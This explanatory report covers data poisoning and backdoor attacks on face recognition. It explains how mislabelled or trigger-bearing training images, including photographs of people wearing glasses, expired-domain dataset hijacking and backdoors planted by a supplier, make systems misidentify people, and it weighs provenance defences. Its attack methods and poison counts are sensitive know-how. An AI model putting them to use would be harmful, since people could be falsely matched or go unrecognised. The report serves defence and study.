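# Data poisoning of facial recognition: how corrupted training images cause misidentification, and how to defend against them

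## How a face recogniser learns, and what it means to poison its training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In facial recognition, these examples are photographs of faces, each labelled with the person's identity. An attacker who can add photographs, change their pixels or change their labels can alter what the trained system does months later. The system may mistake one chosen person for another, or fail to recognise someone it should recognise. A training photograph that an attacker has added, altered or relabelled for this purpose is a poisoned image. The poison rate is the share of such images in the training set, and the poison count is their number. The target identity is the person whom the attacker wants the system to report or to fail to recognise.

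The harm a poisoned image can do depends on the recogniser's design, and two designs in the research literature behave quite differently.

### Classifiers and embedding networks

Suppose a firm wants a door that opens for its 200 employees. The simplest recogniser is a classifier with 200 outputs, one per person. A neural network reduces a photograph to a list of numbers, $x$. Its last layer holds a weight vector $W_j$ for each person $j$ and computes a score $W_j^\top x$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person named in the label, averaged over the training images. The label therefore determines the direction of each step, so if a photograph of Alice carries Bob's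 name, each pass over it raises Bob's score on Alice's face.

This is closed-set recognition, in which the system chooses among the people in its training set. It has no output for a stranger, and adding employee 201 means training it again. In *SoK*, a survey and set of experiments on whole face recognition systems, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) object that most earlier work on poisoned face recognisers attacked closed-set classifiers, while current systems do open-set recognition. Open-set systems compare the faces of people who were never in the training set.

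Open-set recognition needs an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that two photographs of one person land close together and photographs of two people land far apart. Engineers commonly still train the network as a classifier, on tens of thousands of other people, and throw the last layer away afterwards. The ordinary softmax loss suits this badly. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, point out that it separates the training identities without explicitly pulling each person's photographs together, and that performance suffers when pose or age varies a lot. Their remedy is a margin loss. With the softmax written out and simplified, the loss for a single training image $i$ is

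$$\ell_i=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y_i}\exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]\big)\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the labelled identity of image $i$, and the sum over $j$ covers all other identities. Training lowers the average of $\ell_i$ over a batch of images. Deng and colleagues rescale the embedding (512 numbers) and every weight vector $W_j$ to a fixed length, so only their directions matter. $W_j$ then acts as a centre for identity $j$, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between that centre and the image's embedding. The factor $s$, which they set to 64, multiplies the cosines before the softmax. The margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

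Suppose a photograph's embedding lies 60 degrees from its own centre and 80 degrees from the nearest rival. Without a margin, the scores are $64\cos 60° = 32$ and $64\cos 80° \approx 11$. The right identity scores much higher, so the loss is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing more from the photograph. With the margin, the first score becomes $64\cos 88.6° \approx 1.5$. The photograph now counts as badly wrong, and training keeps moving its embedding towards its own centre until it is closer to that centre than to any rival by the full margin. In a toy experiment with eight people and two-number embeddings, Deng and colleagues found blurred boundaries between neighbours under plain softmax and clear gaps under the margin loss. The exact margin matters little, as accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, stayed between 99.41% and 99.53% for margins from 0.4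 to 0.55.

The same mechanism causes problems when labels are wrong. A photograph of Alice with Bob's name on it lies far from Bob's centre, and the margin lowers its score further. In a later, longer version of their paper, Deng and colleagues report that such an image generates a large, misdirected loss and impairs training. They were concerned with accidental errors, since most face datasets come from web searches on a list of celebrity names, but the network cannot distinguish these errors from deliberate ones.

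Discarding the last layer also changes the attacker's problem. A mislabelled photograph in a classifier's training data affects an output that the working system will use. An embedding network loses that output before the system is installed, so the attack works only if it changes where the network places faces in the embedding space, including the faces of people who were not in the training data.

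### One face, from camera to decision

An embedding network is one part of a working system. Le Roux and colleagues describe the usual sequence of steps. For example, a woman walks up to the office door and claims to be employee 117.

1. Detection. A neural network searches the camera frame for faces and returns a box around hers, along with the coordinates of a few landmarks on it.
2. Alignment. Ordinary geometry, with no learning in it, uses the landmarks to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. This step is worth having: Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a gain from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, an early embedding network.
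3. Liveness check. A second neural network, the antispoofer, estimates whether the camera sees a living face or a printed or replayed picture. A low score ends the attempt.
4. Embedding. A third network turns the aligned face, now a square of 112 by 112 pixels, into 512 numbers.
5. Matching. The system compares those numbers with a stored reference and accepts or refuses.

The stored reference, called a template, comes from enrolment. When employee 117 joined the firm, her face went through the same steps and the system saved the resulting embedding. No retraining took place. The matcher measures the cosine similarity between the stored embedding $e_1$ and the new one $e_2$,

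$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|},$$

and accepts if it reaches a threshold $\tau$. Le Roux and colleagues write the test as a distance that must not exceed a limit, $d(e_1,e_2)\le\delta$. For embeddings of equal length the two rules are equivalent. Three of the five steps are trained networks, each with a training set of its own, and an attacker can poison any of them.

The door in this example performs verification, or one-to-one comparison, which checks whether a person is who she claims to be. A police search of a photograph database performs identification, or one-to-many comparison, which compares one face with every template in a gallery. Both can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the system accepts images of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two images of the same person. The false match rate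 is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts. Raising $\tau$ lowers the false match rate but produces more false non-matches.

Deng and colleagues report that their model accepted 97.27% of same-person comparisons on the benchmark IJB-C, with the threshold set so that one in 10,000 different-person comparisons passes. That may be accurate enough to control a door. In an identification search through 10,000 strangers, the same threshold would give at least one false match about 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Identification therefore needs a much stricter threshold. A poisoning attacker wants to cause either false matches or false rejections at will, for chosen people, at whatever threshold the operator has set.

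### The attacker's problem in two levels

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of poisoning and its defences, write the attack as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{X_p\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta'),\,y^{adv}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(X_p\cup X_c,\theta),\,Y\big)$$

- $X_c$ is the set of clean training images and $X_p$ the set of poisoned ones. $Y$ holds the labels of both.
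- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisoned images the attacker is able, or willing, to use. A typical limit is that no pixel may move by more than a small amount.
- $F$ is the network and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that falls as outputs approach the desired ones.
- $\theta'$ is the set of weights that the victim ends up with.
- $x^t$ is the image on which the attacker wants an error, and $y^{adv}$ is the answer the attacker wants for it.

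The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains as usual on all the data they have and keeps the weights with the lowest training loss. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who cannot set $\theta$ directly and can only choose $X_p$, judging the choice by what the resulting model does with $x^t$. To degrade the system for everybody, the attacker would replace the left-hand part with the average loss on ordinary test images and maximise it. An embedding network has no output label to target, so the natural objective is to raise the similarity between the attacker's embedding and the victim's template above $\tau$.

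Solving this problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must retrain the network to see the effect of each small change to a poisoned image. Goldblum and colleagues treat most practical attacks as ways to avoid that computation. Many involve no optimisation. The attacker pastes a pattern onto some photographs, changes the names attached to them, and relies on the network to learn to associate the pattern with the new name.

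### Origins in worm and spam filters

Data poisoning is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for network worms. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from its users' mail, by sending it messages containing a whole dictionary of English words. The user or the filter correctly marked these messages as spam, so SpamBayes learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. With 101 such messages added to a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. A narrower version used words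 that the attacker expected in one particular message, and kept that message out of the inbox 90% of the time when the attacker was well informed.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) then worked on the two-level problem directly in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its solution shifts smoothly as a training point moves, so the effect of a small change can be calculated. They copied an image of a handwritten digit, say a 7, and labelled it as a 1. They retrained the machine with it, calculated which change of pixels would most increase the error on a separate set of images, moved the image a small step that way, and repeated. In their example runs, adding a single such image to 100 clean ones raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of that increase came from the optimisation,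 since an image with only its label flipped raised the error significantly less.

Those runs favoured the attacker, who knew the victim's training data and algorithm, and the training set was tiny. Biggio and colleagues also note that results varied widely between runs. The experiment established that a well-chosen point can do far more harm than a random error, and that an attacker can find such a point by calculation. It can't be used to estimate how many photographs an attacker would need against a network trained on millions.

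Poisoning attacks on face recognisers came with deep networks. In 2017 Chen and colleagues poisoned a recogniser so that a pair of glasses would set off an error. The glasses are a trigger, a pattern or object in a face image that activates the planted error. The learned response to the trigger is called a backdoor, and it stays hidden as long as the trigger is absent.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

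Against a face recogniser an attacker may want to pass as someone else (impersonation), to go unrecognised, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, or to make the system useless for everyone. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, impersonation and obfuscation are integrity violations, because the system runs but gives the answers the attacker prefers. General degradation is an availability breakdown. Their taxonomy divides poisoning into four classes, which look like this with faces:

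| NIST class | What the finished model gets wrong | What the attacker controls | An example with faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability poisoning | Inputs in general | Training data | Staff throughout a building fail at the door |
| Targeted poisoning | A few chosen inputs | Training data | One man's ordinary photograph matches another man's |
| Backdoor poisoning | Inputs that carry the trigger | Training data and the image shown later | Anyone in a certain pair of glasses passes as the target identity |
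| Model poisoning | Whatever the attacker builds in | The model's weights | A supplier delivers a network with a planted error |

Model poisoning needs no poisoned images, so it falls slightly outside the subject of this report, though a supplier with that much access can combine both methods. The word "targeted" has two meanings. NIST uses it for attacks on a small number of chosen inputs, while Kilany and Mahfouz use it for attacks that produce one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. A backdoor that makes the system identify every wearer of the glasses as the managing director is targeted in Kilany and Mahfouz's sense, but NIST puts it in a different class.

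Attackers are classed from white-box to black-box by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the network's design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and typically prepares the poisoned images on a substitute model, hoping they will also work on the real one. Vassilev and colleagues call the wide range of cases in between gray-box. Le Roux and colleagues instead use the terms to describe what an attacker can control. They call an attacker who can only poison data black-box, and one who also controls the training procedure white-box. The term "black-box attack" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

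An attacker may be able to add images, alter the pixels of existing ones, or change labels, in any combination. Le Roux and colleagues represent the tampering as a pair of functions, $(x,y)\mapsto(\mathcal{T}(x),\mathcal{A}(y))$, applied to a fraction $\beta$ of the training set. $\mathcal{T}$ changes the picture, $\mathcal{A}$ changes the label, and $\beta$ is the poison rate. If the resulting label names the wrong person, the image is mislabelled poison, also called dirty-label or poison-label. If $\mathcal{A}$ leaves the label alone and the name still looks right to a human checker, the image is correctly labelled poison, also called clean-label. Leaving the label alone makes the attack harder but also more realistic, since many attackers can upload a photograph but few can edit the database that names it.

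Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters only the image shown to a finished model, for instance by adding faint noise that shifts the embedding. An evasion attacker has to prepare every image meant to fool the system. After a successful targeted poisoning, the attacker may need to do nothing more, because the model has learned the error and makes it on ordinary photographs. Backdoors combine features of both, and according to Vassilev and colleagues they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments (2014)* points out that poisoning can also reach systems that retrain on data collected in use, so a door camera that learns from its own visitors is exposed for as long as it runs.

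### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. In an embedding system it depends on the threshold, and a loose threshold lets impostors through even without poisoning, so the rate is meaningful only when compared with the false match rate of a clean model at the same threshold. Experimenters also report clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary images that carry no trigger and are not targeted by the attack. General degradation lowers clean accuracy, which is why Vassilev and colleagues consider availability attacks usually detectable by routine monitoring. A good backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so an operator who tests only on ordinary photographs will not notice it.

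The poison rate can also understate an attack. Nelson and colleagues report that when their attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. A similar problem arises with faces. The training set MS1MV2, which Deng and colleagues used, holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, or about 68 per person. A hundred poisoned images under one person's name would be a poison rate of less than 0.002%, but they would outnumber that person's genuine photographs.

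## How poisoned images get into a training set, and how provenance checks keep them out

An attacker has to get poisoned photographs past whoever assembles the training set, and how hard that is depends on where the photographs come from. A developer may scrape them from the web, download a public dataset, pay contractors to collect and label them, or instead download a network that someone else has trained. People with access to the developer's own storage can also add poisoned images. Provenance checks, which record where each image came from and whether it has changed since, work well on some of these routes and hardly at all on others.

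### Scraped photographs

The makers of WebFace260M, a collection of 260 million faces, took about four million celebrity names from the databases Freebase and IMDb and searched Google Images for each, according to *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021). An attacker could poison such a collection by publishing a web page with their own picture captioned with the target's name. If the search engine returns the picture for that name, the scraper saves it under the wrong identity, and to the developer it looks like any other search result. This route takes little effort but may fail, because the attacker can't make the search engine return the picture or stop an automatic filter from removing it.

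A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A hash recorded when the scraper saves an image can therefore be used to check whether the file has changed since then, but not whether the image was already poisoned.

The controls that do apply restrict where images come from. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible. For images crawled from the open web, it suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites. A developer could also cap the number of photographs of one person taken from any single site, so an attacker would need many sites to plant a hundred. Both rules let in more photographs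 of celebrities than of other people, because most people's photographs appear on only one or two sites. An attacker with enough domains can satisfy either rule, and neither would detect that someone had altered the pixels of a correctly named photograph before it spread.

Official photographs come with better evidence of who is in them. The AI Incident Database records press reports that South Korea's government shared roughly 170 million face images of airport travellers, which companies used to train an immigration system. To poison such a collection, an attacker would have to tamper with it at the ministry or during the handover. Few developers can get such data, and the database lists the Korean case because of how the government shared the images.

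### Why face datasets hide poison

If an attacker adds a hundred mislabeled images to a face dataset of a million, they won't stand out, because datasets of that size already contain many wrong labels. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) hand-sorted 3.7 million images from MS-Celeb-1M and 2.7 million from MegaFace, then the two largest public face datasets, into correct, doubtful and wrong identities. Their cleaned versions kept only 1.76 million and 1.5 million images, respectively. They conclude that face datasets of more than a million images typically have over 30% label noise.

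Newer collections are cleaner. WebFace42M, the filtered part of WebFace260M, contains less than 10% noise by its makers' estimate from samples, which could still mean up to four million bad images. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) audited MS1MV3, a cleaned descendant of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.18 million images under 93,431 identities. The audit found 1,887 groups of identity folders in which the same person apparently had more than one label. An automatic check also flagged about 51,000 images as drawings, statues and other things that are not photographs of real people. The audit did not count photographs filed under the wrong person's name, which is the defect a poisoner would add. Its search for duplicates compared images only within each identity, so it would have missed a photograph of Alice copied into Bob's folder.

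The split identities also make poisoning harder to detect. If a checker finds Alice's face under two labels, the most likely explanation is an ordinary collection error. Mislabelled faces are also harder for people to spot than a dog labelled "lorry", because nobody knows 93,431 strangers by sight, and one stranger can look quite different at 20 and at 60.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a recogniser can still work well after training on data this noisy. They trained networks with A-Softmax, a margin loss like the one in ArcFace, and tested how often each picked out the right person from a gallery of more than a million images. The network trained on the noisy sample of 3.7 million images succeeded 70.56% of the time, and the one trained on the cleaned set of 1.76 million reached 73.53%. Training on the whole uncleaned dataset of 8.6 million images gave 73.99%. The extra data made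 up for the noise, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has little reason to clean the data.

Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted a clean dataset and found that label flips, where a photograph carries the name of someone else in the dataset, did much more damage than photographs of people outside the dataset. They chose the flips at random, so the result doesn't show how many a poisoner would need.

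### Lists of web addresses and expired domains

Some curators publish no photographs at all, because of copyright, privacy or storage costs. They publish a list of web addresses, each with a label, and every user downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can get between the list and the user:

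1. The curator views an image, labels it and publishes its address.
2. The owner of the website stops paying for the domain name, which goes back on sale.
3. The attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the old address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the attacker's image with the curator's label.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker controls a domain that hosts images on a dataset's published list, but can't edit the names in that list. This hardly limits an attack on face data, because the list shows whose photographs are on which domains. The attacker can replace a photograph with one of another person, which then carries the wrong name. The user sees a normal download from a published list.

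In 2022 Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets, three of which were face datasets. The image counts in the fourth column are calculated from their percentages.

| Face dataset | Images | On expired domains | An attacker could buy for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32%, about 190 images | at least 15 |
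| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61%, about 610 images | at least 7 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17%, about 4,400 images | at least 3 |

The other datasets, which hold captioned images, are newer, and $1,000 bought a smaller share of them, between 0.01% and 0.12%. Control of at least 0.01% of each dataset cost less than $60 a year. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

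For face datasets, this shows only that an attacker could get images in, not that those images would cause misidentification. Carlini and colleagues did simulate a complete attack, but on LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned pictures, where replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The three face datasets are also old. MS1MV3 consists of ready-cropped face images, so buying a domain doesn't let an attacker change them.

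Hashes work well against this attack. The curator publishes a hash for every image, and the download script discards any file that doesn't match. FaceScrub and PubFig publish hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them, and PubFig's users had to run the check separately. VGG Face had no hashes. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their images, but none of the six was a face dataset.

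Hash checks also reject harmless images, because website owners often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one captioned dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A perceptual hash still matches after small changes to a picture, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches too.

A curator can avoid the loss by publishing a signed snapshot, an archive of the images signed with a private key so that users can verify who published it and that nobody has changed it. The curator needs the right to redistribute people's photographs, and the archive preserves whatever was online when the curator copied it, including any poisoned images. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots could poison 6.5% of its English articles,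 even though moderators would later undo the edits.

### Collectors and labellers

When people label the images, the trainer has to trust the labellers. *WebFace260M* (2022) reports that the makers of the UMDFaces dataset combined automatic tools with workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To corrupt the labels, an attacker needs only a worker's account or a job at the labelling contractor. The trainer receives a finished file of images and names, and usually cannot tell who assigned each name unless the contract requires a record.

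Wang and colleagues measured how well honest labellers do. They collected photographs of 30 celebrities, added 20% images of other people, and gave volunteers three labelling tasks. Those who drew a box around the right person's face found over 90% of the genuine faces and wrongly accepted under 10% of the others, at 180 to 300 faces an hour. Those who only answered yes or no labelled more than 1,000 faces an hour but were the worst at rejecting wrong faces. The researchers note that yes-or-no questions are perhaps the most popular way to clean a face dataset.

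Double labelling sends each image to two people who work separately and keeps it only if they agree. A dishonest labeller's false label then gets through only if an honest labeller makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 8.7% for the box-drawing task. At that rate, about nine in a hundred wrong faces would still get through, and lookalikes would presumably get through more often. Double labelling fails if one attacker runs both accounts, and assigning images at random helps prevent this. It also lets through poisoned images with correct labels, since both labellers would rightly approve the name.

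### Insiders

An employee with write access to the stored dataset can change names or swap files after labelling is finished, and the dataset will look unchanged to the training team.

The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person sign the changes they make. A log that allows additions but no deletions records every change, with a new entry even for a cropped or resized copy. Before each training run, the team checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops and audits the data. Files altered by an intruder without a valid signing key will fail that check.

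An insider whose job includes correcting labels will pass a provenance check. The signature is genuine and the log accurately shows that this person relabeled a hundred photographs, but someone has to read the log and question why. Requiring a second person to approve label changes would make this attack harder, though it would also slow down corrections.

### Models bought or downloaded

A buyer of a pretrained network has no dataset to check. *FIDA* (2026), which presents an attack on networks that turn faces into embeddings, assumes a malicious supplier who plants a backdoor in a clean network. The supplier doesn't know what the buyer will use the network for and has no part in the buyer's later training. The backdoored network performs normally on ordinary faces, and a hash can only confirm that the buyer has the file the supplier published.

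Testing a model on arrival may miss a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports on BadBone, an attack on general image models. Its backdoor stays inactive until the buyer adapts the model by prompt learning, a lightweight form of customisation. The trigger worked 0.10% of the time before that step, no more often than on a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Two of the six published defences the researchers tried failed to flag any of the poisoned models. The researchers used standard image tests rather than face recognition, but their results are a good reason to repeat security tests after customisation.

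The joint guidance advises buyers to require suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier can honestly certify this even if the data contains poisoned images that nobody has found.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, including how they collect it, where it comes from, and how they label and clean it. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 15(5) names data poisoning and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. Neither article requires hashes or sets an acceptable level of label noise.

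Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The law firm VdA says the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Remote biometric identification, such as a search for faces in a crowd, is in the stand-alone group. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the office door that checks employee 117 would not be high-risk under that heading. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's commentary on the proposal.

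The joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners is voluntary and much more specific. It advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid it for now, and says nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at web scale. Some of its advice suits face recognition poorly. For example, it treats abrupt changes in a system's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as natural drift. This test would miss a good backdoor, which wouldn't change performance abruptly.

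### The record of real incidents

As of October 2026, no case has been publicly documented of an attacker poisoning the training data of a face recognition system in use. The security firm NCC Group demonstrated poisoned face authentication in *Machine Learning 102* (2023), but on a model it had built for the purpose. The closest real-world example is people altering their own photographs to avoid recognition, with tools such as Fawkes, which has been downloaded more than 500,000 times according to *Data Poisoning Won’t Save You From Facial Recognition*.

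Face recognition has done documented harm for reasons other than poisoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, which it ties to misidentification and not to tampering. Criminals also have easier options than poisoning. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, a testing laboratory's chief technologist describes the rapid growth of injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds false video into the system in place of the camera feed. The fraudster doesn't need access to training data or have to wait for a developer to retrain the system.

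The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a working backdoor gives an operator no reason to investigate and a single false match looks like an ordinary error. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In one captioned dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which served advertisements, and in a sample of domains from LAION-400M they found nothing malicious. They did not report such a search for the three face datasets.

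## Mislabelled images: making one person, or anyone with a trigger, pass as another

The damage from mislabelled training photographs depends on how many similar photographs carry the same wrong name and on what they have in common. An attacker can label one person's photographs with another person's name, or put the same object, such as a pair of glasses, in photographs of many people and label them all with one name. Anyone who later wears the glasses then passes as the person named. Researchers developed both attacks on closed-set classifiers, so the success rates may not hold for systems that compare embeddings.

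### Changing labels and nothing else

Suppose an attacker relabels $f$ of Alice's 100 training photographs as Bob, and the network cannot tell these photographs from the rest. It then has to give Bob the same probability, $q$, on all 100. If Alice gets the remaining probability, the total loss on these photographs is

$$-f\log q-(100-f)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=f/100$. Bob's probability ends up equal to his share of the labels. If the system names a person only when the probability is at least 0.85, the attacker must relabel 85 photographs before Alice passes as Bob. Relabelling 16 is enough to stop the system recognising Alice, because her own probability then falls to 0.84. In this simple model, making someone unrecognisable is about five times cheaper than impersonation.

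By the same reasoning, wrong labels scattered over a whole dataset should do little harm, since the correct labels still outnumber them everywhere. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, found roughly this with networks that separate real faces from computer-generated ones. Flipping about 25% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.04. They then put a chessboard pattern on 5% of the training faces and labelled those faces as real, and the network trained on them classified fake faces with the pattern as real. Their networks chose between two labels and did not identify anyone, so we can infer little about face recognition from the exact percentages.

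A real network can often tell Alice's photographs apart, and it has enough weights to memorise the wrongly labelled ones individually. When it does, the wrong labels affect only those photographs and close copies of them. This makes it harder to change how the system identifies Alice in general, but an attacker can change the result for one particular photograph with very little poison.

### Five copies of one photograph

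Most later work on poisoned face recognisers builds on an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They used YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of cropped video frames, and dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They split these into a training set, a test set with ten images per person, and a separate pool for making poisoned images. Their attacker therefore never saw the training data, and also knew nothing about the victim's network.

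That network, DeepID, has nine layers and takes images of 47 by 55 pixels. Trained on clean data, it identified 97.83% of the test images correctly. Chen and colleagues counted an answer only if its probability was above 0.85, and treated anything lower as "not sure".

In their simplest attack, the attacker chooses one face photograph, $k$, and draws five noisy copies of it from the set

$$\Sigma(k)=\{\mathrm{clip}(k+\delta)\,:\,\delta\in[-5,5]^{H\times W\times 3}\}.$$

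$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, and $\delta$ shifts each pixel's three colour values by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The clip function keeps the results on that scale. The attacker files the five copies under the target's name. After training, the researchers tested the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In one run, the network identified a photograph of a man, Kevin Satterfield, as a woman, Louisa Baileche. They repeated the experiment ten times, and the attack succeeded on every copy each time, with probabilities close to 1. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

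The 100% figure comes from test images that differed from the poisoned ones only by noise that a person can hardly see. The experiment therefore shows that the network memorised a photograph, not that Satterfield could pass as Baileche in front of a camera on another day, in different light. Chen and colleagues got the same result with 50 new photographs of their friends, but they again used each photograph both to make the poison and to test it. An attacker who can submit a stored image file could use this attack unchanged. Someone who has to face a live camera would presumably need to poison the data with many different photographs of themselves.

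### A pair of glasses as the trigger

With a trigger, the attack no longer depends on one photograph, or even on one person. Two groups arrived at this idea independently in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they added images with a trigger and a false label to the training data. They built a digit reader that failed when a small "x" appeared in the corner of the image, and a street-sign recogniser that mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note for a speed limit sign. The sign recogniser's accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point.

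Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process. Chen and colleagues allowed theirs only to add images, which is closer to the position of a dishonest labeller or someone who plants photographs on the web. They tried several ways of putting a trigger into a face. The first blends a pattern $k$ over the whole photograph $x$:

$$\Pi^{\text{blend}}_{\alpha}(k,x)=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

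The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. The attacker can keep it low in the training images, which someone might check, and raise it in the test image used to fool the system. With a picture of Hello Kitty blended into 115 training images at 2% and into the test image at 20%, the attack succeeded 83% of the time. A pattern of random noise was harder to see. With the noise blended into the same number of training images at 20% and into the test image at 50%, the attack succeeded 97.43% of the time.

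Nobody can walk past a camera with Hello Kitty blended into the whole scene, so the second method pastes an accessory onto the face. The accessory image has transparent parts. Let $m_{i,j}$ be 0 where the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is transparent, and 1 where it shows the accessory. The poisoned photograph $x'$ is then

$$x'_{i,j}=m_{i,j}\,k_{i,j}+(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j}.$$

The pixels of the glasses replace the pixels of the face they cover, and the rest of the photograph stays the same. Chen and colleagues used purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses in several sizes. With medium-size glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%. Glasses that were not in the poisoned images never produced the target's name.

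Anyone checking the target's folder would see 57 strangers in identical glasses. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, blending the glasses into the training images at 20% and showing them at full strength during testing. This makes the glasses hard to see, though the folder still contains the wrong faces. With 57 images, the purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time. The black frames mostly failed, with large ones succeeding 7.25% of the time with 57 images and medium ones 22.13% with 115. The researchers suggest the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pattern tested succeeded more than 90% of the time.

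The researchers then tested the attack with real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, in black sunglasses and in red-framed reading glasses, giving 50 photographs. To test one friend, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images with faint glasses, so the network had never seen the test person's face. With the sunglasses, two of the five people passed as the target from every angle after 40 poisoned images, but the other three did not even after 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, although 80 poisoned images were enough for each person to pass from at least one angle. The experiment shows that ordinary glasses can work as a trigger on a stranger's face, but it is too small to show how often they would. With five photographs per person, each success or failure moves the rate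 by 20 percentage points.

### Why 57 images are enough

Fifty-seven images among 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.01%, but the result seems much less surprising when the images are counted by name. The average person in the dataset has about 468 images, so 57 poisoned ones would make up about 11% of the images under the target's name. In each pass through the data, or epoch, the researchers drew 90 images per person so that people with many photographs would not dominate. About ten of the target's 90 would then be poisoned, and over 450 epochs the network would train on each poisoned image nearly 80 times. These figures are approximate. The 600,000 images include those held back for testing and for making poison, so the true poison share is somewhat higher. It also depends on the target, since some people had far more images than others. For the same reason, counting images per name,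 one of several simple defences that Chen and colleagues considered, would not reveal the attack.

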